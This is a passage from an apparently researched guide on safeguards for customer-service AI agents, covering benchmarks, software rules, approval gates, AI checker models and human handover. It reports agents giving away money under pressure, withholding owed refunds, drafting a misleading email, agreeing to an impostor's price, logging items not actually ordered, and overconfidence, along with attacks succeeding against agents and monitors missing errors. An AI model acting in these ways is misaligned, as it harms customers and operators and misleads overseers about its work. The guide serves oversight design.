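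This result is partly due to how τ-bench grades runs. It checks the final records, so a run with an extra cancellation is almost certain to fail, while an extra lookup doesn't change the records. The comparison still helps engineers decide where to put safeguards, because only 14% to 18% of the agents' steps changed a record.

### When the customer has to do some of the work

Only the agent can change anything in the shop and airline tasks, but in technical support the customer has the phone. τ²-bench (Barres et al.) therefore includes telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has 30 tools, half for checking a simulated phone and half for changing its settings. The agent can look up the account and change the mobile plan, but it has to guide the customer through any check or change on the phone itself.

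In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". The agent finds his account and asks him to check the connection, and he reports that airplane mode is on. He turns it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, which the phone doesn't recognize. It has him take the card out and put it back, which restores the signal. The phone had two problems, so an agent that stopped after fixing airplane mode would have failed.

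The simulated customer uses a tool only when the agent asks, and takes one action at a time. At the end, a program checks whether the phone works. The test uses 114 tasks, selected from 2,285 that combine faults from 15 groups. Some faults hide others. For example, a customer who can't send picture messages may first need a working connection.

GPT-4.1 passed 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Agents tended to do better with one customer, a 41-year-old office administrator who uses a phone every day, than with another, a 64-year-old retired librarian who worries that a reboot will delete her photos.

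#### Separating reasoning from coordination

To find out why agents failed, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three ways:

- **With a customer.** The agent guides the customer as usual.
- **Alone.** The agent gets a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools, including those for the phone.
- **With the plan.** The agent gets the exact sequence of steps and only has to carry them out with the customer.

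GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than when it worked alone, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points lower. Both models did better with the plan than without it, and o4-mini improved more.

Having the agent work alone is close to testing it with a perfect written request. If it fails alone, the customer's wording can't be the cause, so the agent has reasoned or planned badly. Adding the 18 points to GPT-4.1's 34% gives a success rate of about 52% alone, so it failed about 48 tasks in 100 even without a customer. The same calculation for o4-mini gives about 67%, or about 33 failures in 100.

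Both models still had more than half of their failures when the customer was removed, although Barres and colleagues call communication and coordination a critical bottleneck. Some of the failures that disappeared were also due to the simulated customer's own mistakes. In 3 of the 50 telecom conversations that people reviewed, it made a mistake serious enough to prevent success.

Agents struggled with long tasks whether they worked alone or with a customer. With a customer, their success rate fell to almost zero when a task needed more than seven actions. Working alone raised the success rate by 30 to 40 points on short tasks, but by less than 20 on long ones. A more detailed written procedure helped slightly in both conditions, but it made the agents perform worse when they already had the exact plan. The researchers suspect that having two sets of instructions confused the agents.

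#### Current scores

These models are long out of date. On Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, two models, JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2, now score 99.1% on the telecom tasks with a customer. Working alone could add at most 0.9 points, so on this test the drop has practically disappeared for the best models.

Agents may still struggle to plan around real customers, since GPT-5.4 sometimes did much worse on telecom tasks with the difficult customers that Xie and colleagues evolved. The telecom tasks have also been public since 2025, so some models may have learned them in training. The bank tasks depend less on guiding the customer and more on how rules interact, and the highest score on them in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* is only 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max.

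Sharing control by voice is still hard. In *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia et al., 2026), voice agents guide a simulated pedestrian through a city of eight by eight blocks. The agent has a map and the walker's approximate position, but it can't see which way the walker is facing. Its route tool gives compass directions, so it has to infer the walker's heading before it can say "turn around". The walker may also keep moving while the agent speaks, so an instruction can be wrong by the time the walker hears it.

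Some scenarios test whether the agent can revise its plan. Street closures that aren't marked on its map block every route it can see and leave one detour. In other scenarios, the walker mentions a second destination only on reaching the first. The best of five commercial agents succeeded in 53.3% of conversations, though there were only nine scenarios, each run five times under realistic sound conditions. A conversation counted as a success only if the walker took a reasonably direct route and ended the call at the right door, so in some of the failures the walker may have arrived by a long detour.

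### Plans that last for weeks

A support chat may be over in minutes, but Andon Labs' agents at the café in Sweden and the shop in San Francisco have to keep to plans for much longer. When an agent recruits a barista, as the café's did, it needs access to what it told the applicant about pay or hours in the interview when it writes the offer. By then, supplier emails and messages from other agents may have pushed the interview out of its context window. An agent running the shop has the same problem with a shift it has promised an employee.

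When the context window fills up, the scaffold has to remove something, usually the oldest text. The loss is small if the agent can get the text back by repeating a search, but a search can't recover a spoken promise that nobody wrote down. In the bank test, Shi and colleagues deleted the oldest search results first and left a marker to show that the agent could repeat the search. They rarely had to delete anything, since even the model that searched most exceeded its limit in only about 1% to 3% of runs.

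Agents keep notes, as Claudius did in Anthropic's office shop. A note is shorter than the events it describes, so the agent has to decide what will matter later. It might write that a regular customer gets 10% off her next order and leave out that the offer ends on Friday. When the agent reads the note two weeks later, it can't tell that anything is missing.

Repeated summaries make this worse. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes once a week and has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail each time. After 12 weeks, the chance that the notes still include the detail is 0.95^12, or about 54%. Storing important facts, such as the amount and expiry date of a discount, in fixed fields avoids this loss because the agent doesn't have to rewrite them.

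A larger context window doesn't solve the problem by itself. The bank's documents total about 195,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read), and some models can take in all the documents at once. When Shi and colleagues gave models all the documents, the best success rate was about 12%, compared with 25.5% for the best agent that had to search them. Too much irrelevant text apparently distracts a model even when all the text fits in its context window.

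Notes can also record lessons from earlier work. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on τ²-bench and found gains on the airline and shop tasks, but a slight drop in telecom. With the stored lessons, the agent solved 62.5% of telecom tasks at least once in three attempts, up from 57.5%, but it solved no telecom task all three times. The paper suggests that a lesson learned with one customer can fail with another who responds differently. If so, an operator should be more cautious with notes about how to handle people than with notes about rules.

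### Checks before an irreversible step

The best measured remedy comes from Cuadron and colleagues. Before the agent changes a record, a helper model reminds it of the relevant rules, describes the change in plain words and asks the customer to confirm it. The helper also condenses the conversation and brings back the parts that seem most relevant to the customer's latest message. The table shows success rates on the corrected τ-bench tasks, where a simulated customer gave the confirmations.

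| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with | Shop, without | Shop, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, and the other two models' changes on the shop tasks are small enough that they could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking scored 58.0% with neither safeguard, 68.0% with the reminder alone, 68.7% with the confirmation alone and 78.7% with both. On the shop tasks, either safeguard alone raised its score above 80%, and using both did not raise it further.

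The two safeguards catch different mistakes. A passenger can stop the agent from cancelling a flight she wants to keep, but not from breaking a rule she has never heard of. The customer with the lamp would have said yes to the black one, so only a reminder that the order allows a single change would have prevented the problem with her kettle. A good confirmation would include that rule: "After this, I can't change or cancel anything else in the order."

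The helper reviews one action at a time. A fuller check would list everything the customer has asked for and hold back the first change until the agent has found out whether each request is possible. Code can enforce this, just as Anthropic required Claudius to research prices before quoting them. If an order allows only one change, the program could also block that change while another item on the list is waiting.

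### Keeping track of what has happened

The list of requests is part of a wider record of the conversation, which also includes the settings the customer has checked, what she found and the changes the agent has made. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested a scaffold that can reset a τ²-bench conversation up to three times while tracking the account settings and test results found so far. The scaffold didn't measurably change the success rate, and it raised the cost of each task by about 20%. A competing method that discarded the test results failed completely.

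So an agent has to keep these facts, but a separate record of them may help little while the conversation still fits in its context window. The paper suggests that the telecom policy already gives the agent a list of things to try, which helps it recover from a wrong start. A separate record should help more when the work lasts weeks and the agent no longer has the original conversation.

### Planning apart from talking

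Engineers can also use separate models for planning and for writing to the customer. The planning model reads the customer's requests, the rules and the records. This separation could keep a persuasive or confusing message from making the agent act hastily.

The evidence for this is indirect. The τ²-bench agents that received the exact plan did better, which shows that good plans help, but those plans came from the test's own solutions, which no shop has. Cuadron and colleagues also found that the choice of helper mattered. On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained about 10 points with a copy of itself as the helper and about twice that with a related model trained to follow instructions. But the helper reviewed actions and didn't plan them.

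Any misunderstanding in the list of requests given to a separate planner would carry over into its plan, and the planner has to run again whenever the customer adds a fact. If it ran only at the start of the bank conversation, its plan would not account for one of the three frozen cards having turned up in a jacket pocket.

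## Approval and fixed procedures before the agent acts

An operator has three ways to check an agent's action before the agent takes it. Suppose the agent is about to refund $200 for a jacket. A procedure is a series of steps the operator tells the agent to follow, such as opening the order record before offering any money. The agent carries out the steps itself, so it can skip one. A software rule is code that runs when the agent makes a tool call and blocks the call unless certain conditions hold, for example that the customer paid at least $200 for the jacket. An approval gate holds the refund until someone, usually an employee, approves it.

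The table shows how each check deals with the failures described so far.

| Failure | Procedure | Software rule | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the customer | Weak, since the agent can follow every step and still say yes | Stops discounts and refunds above a fixed amount | Stops gifts that are obviously too generous |
| Bargaining badly | Makes the agent look up the cost before quoting a price | Stops sales below a minimum price, but not needlessly low prices above it | Can stop a bad deal, but is too slow for every offer |
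| Believing a false claim | Makes the agent look for a record | Stops whatever the record or the customer's account doesn't allow | Works only if the reviewer checks the claim too |
| Inventing facts or promises | Helps if the agent must find the rule before answering | Misses most cases, because the agent makes no tool call | Misses most cases for the same reason |
| Misunderstanding the request | Makes the agent ask the customer to confirm | Can require a confirmation, but can't tell if the customer understood it | Works only if the reviewer reads the conversation |
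| Planning badly | Makes the agent list every request first | Stops steps in an order that the rules forbid | Often misses a step that looks sensible by itself |

Software rules and approval gates also miss wrongful refusals. When an agent keeps money it owes a customer, as some did in Vending-Bench 2, it makes no tool call that a rule or a reviewer could block. To find these cases, the operator could use a program to list every refund request that ended without a refund.

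### What changed in Project Vend

In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. For the second phase, Anthropic told it to research both before answering. Its prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among its most effective changes.

Showing Claudius its costs guarded against selling at a loss, and collecting payment before ordering an item guarded against customers who never paid. Anthropic also gave Claudius no way to pay for its own purchases, so a person had to approve each one.

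Anthropic also switched to newer models and rewrote the instructions, so the separate effect of each change is unknown. A newer model might have quoted better prices without the research step.

The research step was also only an instruction in the prompt, so Claudius could still skip it if a customer wanted a quick answer. Engineers can make steps harder to skip. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, one agent receives a single step of the company's procedure at a time, with only the tools for that step. A separate program decides when the agent moves to the next step. If the first step is to verify the customer, the agent doesn't have a refund tool until it has done so.

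### Rules enforced by software

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) turns the policies of τ²-bench into 45 rules covering the agents' tools. Before each tool call runs, a program checks it against the database and a log of earlier events.

The tests covered five fairly small models. Without the rules, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the rules, they made none. The success rate was 72.7% without the rules and 70.9% with them when the program reported which rule the agent had broken, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the program reported only that the call had not run, the success rate fell to 68.9%, and agents tried the same call again more often.

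Rules can also make agents more successful. In an airline test reported in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a similar program refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the policy didn't allow. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4 to 26), and the share of conversations with a wrongful change fell by 19 points. The checks can also be fast. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the median check took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once.

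However, a program can enforce a rule only if it has the information needed to check it. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counted 43 requirements in the airline policy and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. For example, the agent must get the passenger's explicit confirmation before booking, but a program that checks only the proposed booking can't verify that the passenger agreed to it. Kang and colleagues tested one such program, ToolGuard, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of tasks the agent passed in all four attempts dropped from 72% to 58%, because ToolGuard also blocked many legitimate changes.

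A shop can solve part of this problem by showing the customer a button with the exact change and price, and having the software record the click. The agent then doesn't have to interpret a reply like "ok sure". Sankar and colleagues' rules require a confirmation tied to one specific change, which the agent can use only once. But they simulated the confirmation screen with another model, which sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

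Even perfect rules for tool calls leave the agent free to write anything to the customer. Sankar and colleagues also tested attacks designed to make agents do harm through their replies. The attacks succeeded in 41.0% of customer-service and travel conversations without the rules and 30.2% with them.

### Why the AI manager caught so little

In Project Vend, an AI manager called Seymour Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed the manager's approval and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%. But when Claudius asked to be lenient with customers, Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests as it refused, and it refused more than a hundred.

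The 11% refusal rate doesn't measure how many mistakes the manager, Seymour Cash, caught, because Anthropic doesn't report how many requests deserved a refusal. If most of them were reasonable, the manager was right to approve most of them. Anthropic is sceptical, though, and suggests that the business may have started making money despite its manager. It points out that Seymour Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, since both ran on the same model.

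The effect of shared blind spots follows from a simple formula. Let e be the chance that the agent wrongly grants an improper request, and m the chance that the checker misses an error that the agent has made. Then:

loss rate = e × m

Suppose a model wrongly grants 10 of every 100 improper requests. If a second copy of the model reviewed those ten and its errors were independent of the first's, it would approve one of them, and 1 request in 100 would get through. But the copy is likely to make the same mistakes as the original. If Seymour Cash refused improper requests no more often than other requests, it approved 89% of them (m = 89%), and a reviewer like it would cut the loss rate only from 10 in 100 to 8.9.

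A checker model from another developer should share fewer of the agent's blind spots, but probably still some. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. This happens more often when the models come from the same developer and when both are highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. An operator that replaces both its agent and its checker with better models could therefore lower e but raise m.

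The same model can still be a useful checker if it has a more specific job. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 handle airline tasks and tried several ways of checking its changes with the same model:

| Check before each change | Tasks passed in all four attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| A second copy reads the conversation and the policy | 48% |
| The agent reviews its own action with the policy and a checklist | 50% |
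| A second copy reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist | 58% |

The checklist has a separate question for each requirement, such as whether the passenger has seen a full summary and agreed to it. On tasks where the agent should have refused the request, the copy without a checklist let through 5 of the agent's 10 attempted changes, while the copy with one stopped all 14. In the formula, the checklist reduced m without changing the model. Seymour Cash, by contrast, had sales targets and a general duty to approve decisions.

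The checklist improved results only on tasks where the agent should have refused, not on tasks that required a change. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of refusal tasks that the agent passed in all four attempts fell from 24 to 21.

### An email to MIT

Some mistakes are easy for a person to spot. A customer of one of Andon Labs' vending machines pretended to have $1 million to spend and asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to a computer science laboratory at MIT to ask about licensing its research. In the email, the agent described the vending business as a company serving other businesses and said that it was ready to move quickly. A human reviewer rejected the email before the agent could send it.

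This was a good use of an approval gate because nobody can take back an email and a short delay would have done no harm. The reviewer could also see the problem in the email itself, without investigating whether the customer really had $1 million.

Requiring a person to make the final purchase prevented a more serious mistake. Someone copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only people's names, so it couldn't tell the impostor from the employee. It never bought the laptops, but the requirement applied too late to stop it from agreeing to the price.

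Andon Labs also monitors what its agents do, but most of this monitoring can't block an action. Employees read nearly all the conversations with customers. The agents' other text, including tool calls, reasoning and messages between agents, is too much for people to read, so other models check it in short, overlapping sections and report problems as they appear. Another model periodically reads the history in much longer sections.

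The models that monitor in real time lack context. They are also instructed to look for clear misconduct and obviously harmful content, and a needless $30 refund doesn't look like either. Later reviews provide more context, but the money may be gone by then.

### Setting a limit on refunds

The test for when to ask the customer a question also works for approval. Let e be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, h the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action, V the loss if nobody stops it, and c the cost of a review, including the customer's wait. The operator should require approval if:

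e × h × V > c

Suppose a shop's agent approves 1,000 refunds a month: 800 of $30, 160 of $100 and 40 of $400. In each group, 5% are wrong. A review costs $4, and reviewers stop three out of four wrong refunds. The table compares two refund amounts above which the agent needs approval.

| | No gate | Limit of $200 | Limit of $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds reviewed | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong refunds paid | $2,800 | $2,200 | $1,600 |
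| Cost of reviews | $0 | $160 | $800 |
| Total cost | $2,800 | $2,360 | $2,400 |

The lower limit prevents more wrong refunds but costs the shop slightly more overall. Under the formula, a review saves more than it costs only if the refund is above about $107, so reviewing the $100 refunds loses a little money. If one refund in ten were wrong instead of one in twenty, the break-even point would be about $53, and the lower limit would be cheaper overall.

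When deciding which actions need approval, the operator should count only losses that it or the customer can't recover. If the agent books a $400 hotel room with free cancellation until tomorrow, the operator can undo a mistake at almost no cost, so an employee can review the booking afterward. Cancelling a $60 ticket for a sold-out concert may need approval even though the ticket costs less, because nobody can replace it.

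The limit also has to apply to what the shop gives rather than what it receives. The agent that sold store credit during its Happy Hour was about to take $1,000 and owe $50,000. Checking only the payment would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Operators can also run experiments to find out which actions benefit from review. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly sent half of an agent's proposed tool calls in the τ-bench shop to a stronger model, which could approve them, replace them or ask the customer for more information. When the agent ran on GPT-5 nano, reviewing cancellations and item changes made it more successful, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. When it ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped. A shop could run the same experiment with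 employees as the reviewers, since they may catch different mistakes than a model does.

### How well people review agents' actions

Recent experiments suggest that the refund example was optimistic in assuming that reviewers stop three-quarters of wrong refunds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. In each session, the researchers replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

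The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Programmers reviewing commands may also behave differently from shop staff reviewing refunds. But in Anthropic's data from ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with approval by habit. A high rate is to be expected, though, because most requests are probably harmless. Users are much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. A shop might therefore get more careful reviews by showing an employee the agent's whole plan for a customer at once.

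In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these 7 actions. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

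Another group could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule allowed the action, forbade it or made the agent ask first. The group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Overall, they let through 60% of unrequested actions. Yan assigned part of this group without randomization, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, it suggests that operators should decide as many cases as possible in advance, because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

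Wrong actions are usually much rarer than in Yan's simulated day, which makes them harder for reviewers to catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people miss what they are looking for more often when it is rarer. Adding a second reviewer may not help much, because the rarity affects both reviewers in the same way.

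Reviewers can also trust an agent's account of its work when that account is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used an agent that operates a web browser. One of them used it to order a pizza and side dishes. The agent's log listed three items but the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. It also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

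For a refund, the reviewer should see the order record and the customer's own words next to the agent's explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making it clearer what an action will do and whether it can be undone. Reviewers also need a way to correct an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let a person change an action's details before it runs. An employee could, for example, reduce a $60 refund to $30.

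Even with a good display, reviewers can check only a limited number of actions well. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The paper bases this on a model of fatigue, not a test on people, but the refund example shows how it could happen. If the extra work at the $50 limit leads reviewers to stop only half of the wrong refunds, the shop loses $2,000 to wrong refunds and spends $800 on reviews, for the same $2,800 total it would lose without a gate.

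An operator can measure this effect by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. If the shop planted 20 wrong refunds and its reviewers stopped 9, it would estimate h at 45% and should raise the limit to about $178. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. The paper also recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer, and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds it.

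### Many small losses

With the $200 limit, wrong $30 refunds cost the shop $1,200 a month, more than half of its remaining losses. But reviewing all 800 small refunds would cost $3,200 and save only $900. A software rule is cheaper, such as one that allows each customer one small refund without evidence every three months. The shop could also review a random 80 small refunds each month for $320, which would prevent few losses but would show if the error rate was rising.

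Customers can also split a large request into small ones. In the Wall Street Journal's test, Claudius could eventually place orders of up to $80 by itself. Twelve $80 orders would each have looked acceptable alone, but together they would have used $960 of its initial $1,000. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The operator therefore also needs limits on totals, such as the amount one customer can receive in a month and the amount the agent can spend in a day. A reviewer should see those totals with each request.

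### Waiting for an answer

Approval takes time, and customers have to wait even when their requests are ordinary. A refund can usually wait until the next morning, but if the operator's staff are slow to approve a booking for the last room in a hotel, an honest customer may lose the room because of a check meant for dishonest ones.

Waiting for staff can also make an agent behave erratically. Andon Labs handles refunds by hand, and in 2025 its staff were once slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. After about half an hour, the reasoning of the business's AI manager, Claude Sonnet 4, was full of references to a "payment apocalypse". It created many notes and tasks that had almost no practical meaning and did nothing to advance the refunds. A newer model may react less strongly.

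The scaffold should tell the agent how long approval normally takes, so the agent can tell the customer and move on to other work. The operator has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. For a refund, the agent can keep waiting and give the customer a new date. For a room that the hotel will release at six o'clock, the operator could let the agent book it at five without approval if the customer can still cancel for free.

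## Handing the conversation to a person

Handover is the transfer of a conversation from the agent to a human employee. With an approval gate, the agent keeps talking to the customer and the employee only decides whether to allow a single action. After a handover, the employee writes the replies and makes the decisions. The employee can then correct mistakes in the agent's earlier replies, such as an invented rule, that an approval gate misses because it only checks actions. But the employee has to start from whatever the agent has already said and done.

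A handover can start in three ways:

- The customer asks for a person. Many do: TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that 93% of callers to Riverside's city services line choose a person over the AI. But a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask.
- A fixed rule requires it, for instance whenever a customer reports a stolen card. Rules are predictable, but they cover only the situations their writers thought of.
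- The agent decides that it can't handle the conversation. This can cover situations that nobody foresaw, but only if the agent recognizes when it is likely to be wrong.

In the customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation can lead to a proposed handover to a person, but a fixed program determines whether it happens. The program tracks clarifying questions and requests for a person, so a single keyword doesn't trigger a handover.

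An agent may also need only a quick answer from an employee. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a customer has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends an employee a question with a few possible answers, and uses a default if nobody replies in time. The agent keeps the conversation, and the employee doesn't have to read all of it. (Here the customer could have answered the question herself, probably faster.)

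### When a handover is worth its cost

Let a be the chance that the agent gets the conversation wrong, b the chance that an employee would get it wrong, L the loss from a mistake, and c the cost of the transfer, including the employee's time and the customer's wait. The operator should hand over the conversation if:

a × L > b × L + c

The left side is the expected loss if the agent carries on, and the right side is the expected cost of giving the conversation to an employee. Dividing by L gives the threshold for the agent's error chance:

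a > b + c/L

Suppose a mistake costs $200, employees make one in 2% of conversations, and a transfer costs $6. The threshold is 2% + 6/200, or 5%. With the same employees and transfer cost, it changes with the size of the loss:

| Loss from a mistake | Hand over if the agent's error chance is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 62% |
| $30 | 22% |
| $200 | 5% |
| $1,000 | 2.6% |

For a $5 mistake the threshold is over 100%, so a transfer is never worth its cost. For very large losses the threshold falls toward 2% but never below it, because a transfer can't help if the employee is as likely to be wrong as the agent. Employees also receive the hardest conversations, so the operator should measure their error rate on those. If that rate is 10%, the threshold for a $200 loss rises to 13%.

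*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule, assuming the person never makes mistakes. Under this rule, an agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, which is 97% in the $200 example. Allowing for the employee's mistakes lowers this threshold to 95%.

### Agents that misjudge their own errors

If the agent decides when to hand over, it has to estimate its own chance of error. Suppose it hands over when its estimate is above 5%, but its estimates are always 10 percentage points too low. It will then hand over only when the true chance is above 15%. If the true chance is 12%, the agent estimates 2% and keeps the conversation. The expected loss is $24, compared with $10 for a transfer ($4 for the employee's possible mistakes and $6 for the transfer itself). If its estimates were always 10 points too high, it would hand over every conversation,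 including those with no chance of error.

Agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterward, although the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates.

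DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed the decision to a person. Models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

The models also differed in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted. When the researchers told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini handed over about half of its decisions when that figure was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted this threshold. An operator that switches to another model from the same company could therefore get far more or far fewer handovers with the same instructions.

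Some models made better decisions about whether to ask a person when they were told how much worse a wrong answer would be. Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 75.8%, and having it reason more as well raised the share to 87.1%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, improved only from 62.0% to 63.9% with this information alone, but reached 78.8% when it could also reason at length.

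Training the Qwen model on worked cost calculations made its decisions almost perfect, as long as someone told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, and about 84% of its decisions were right. A service agent normally lacks this figure too, so the operator has to estimate it from past conversations.

An agent's stated confidence can still help decide when to hand a conversation to a person. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that such scores were useful for ranking cases but too high to use as probabilities. An operator could collect the conversations in which the agent was 95% confident and have people check how they ended. If the agent was wrong in 15% of them, its stated 95% confidence corresponds to 85% accuracy, and a $200 decision should go to an employee. The operator would have to repeat the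 check whenever it changed the model.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes a mathematical limit on how far calibration alone can prevent an agent from making false claims about rare facts. A fixed rule that sends certain questions to a person can help there, because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting that it lacks the answer.

### Transferring too often and too late

An agent that transfers too many conversations to employees fills their queue with requests it could have handled. If it transfers a conversation too late, the customer has to repeat herself, and the agent may already have made a mistake, such as refunding the wrong order. Counting transfers doesn't reveal either problem, because an agent could transfer the right number of conversations but choose the wrong ones.

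Researchers have tried to score the timing of transfers since before the current generation of agents. *Time to Transfer* (2020) proposed a measure for chatbots that gives some credit for a transfer close to the right moment. The operator can adjust the formula to penalize early or late transfers more, depending on whether it cares more about its customers' experience or employees' time.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents that can ask a person for missing information. Its measure combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of obstacles that the questions addressed:

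score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same formula can score handovers. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations need a person, and the agent hands over 50, including 30 of those 40. Its precision is 60% (30 of 50) and its recall is 75% (30 of 40), for a score of 67%. An agent that handed over all 1,000 would have perfect recall but 4% precision, for a score of about 8%. No model in HiL-Bench did consistently well on both precision and recall, though the benchmark doesn't test customer service.

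Handovers may be easier for an agent with a narrower job. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports handover precision and recall above 90% for an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. That agent's main job is deciding where to send people, whereas a shop's agent has to recognize when a customer needs a person while it is trying to solve the problem itself.

Benchmarks can also mark correct handovers as failures. In telecom tests described in *MM-tau-p²* (2026), an agent correctly found that a customer's SIM card was locked. It couldn't unlock the card, so it transferred the customer to a person. The language models that graded such conversations sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure. A developer who tuned an agent to such scores might teach it not to transfer customers it can't help. *SCOPE* (2026) avoids this by checking separately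 whether the conversation needed a person and whether the agent provided one. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as a transfer.

Operators can also overestimate how much a new version of an assistant reduces the need for employees if they count only the assistant's replies. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compared two versions of a live assistant in March 2026, with about 1,300 users each. Offers to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%, and replies that transferred the user on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate at which users reached a person barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

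### What the employee needs to know

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the employee who takes over the customer's original request word for word, the agent's progress so far (including failed attempts), the reason for the handover with evidence, and enough detail to resume the work. The agent can propose a next step if it labels the step as a suggestion. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) also recommends passing on the customer's details and telling the customer that a transfer is happening and why.

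Neither list mentions promises, which matter in customer service because the operator may have to honor what its agent said. The employee also needs to know about open doubts, including any claims that nobody has checked. For the customer with the broken lamp, a good note might be:

- She wrote that her new lamp has a broken switch and she needs to send it back.
- The agent set up a return. The shop hasn't paid the refund yet.
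- The agent promised her a return label by email today.
- She asked if "it" would arrive by Friday, so she may be expecting a new lamp.

The scaffold should fill in the second line from the tool-call log, not the agent's own account. The note should also keep the customer's own words, in case the agent misunderstood them.

Some commercial products already give employees context when they take over a conversation from an AI agent. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-generated summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the employee in the same email thread. But the paper notes that none of these features shows whether the employee has understood the case. A simple way to check is for the employee to start by telling the customer what they think she wants, so that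 she can correct any misunderstanding.

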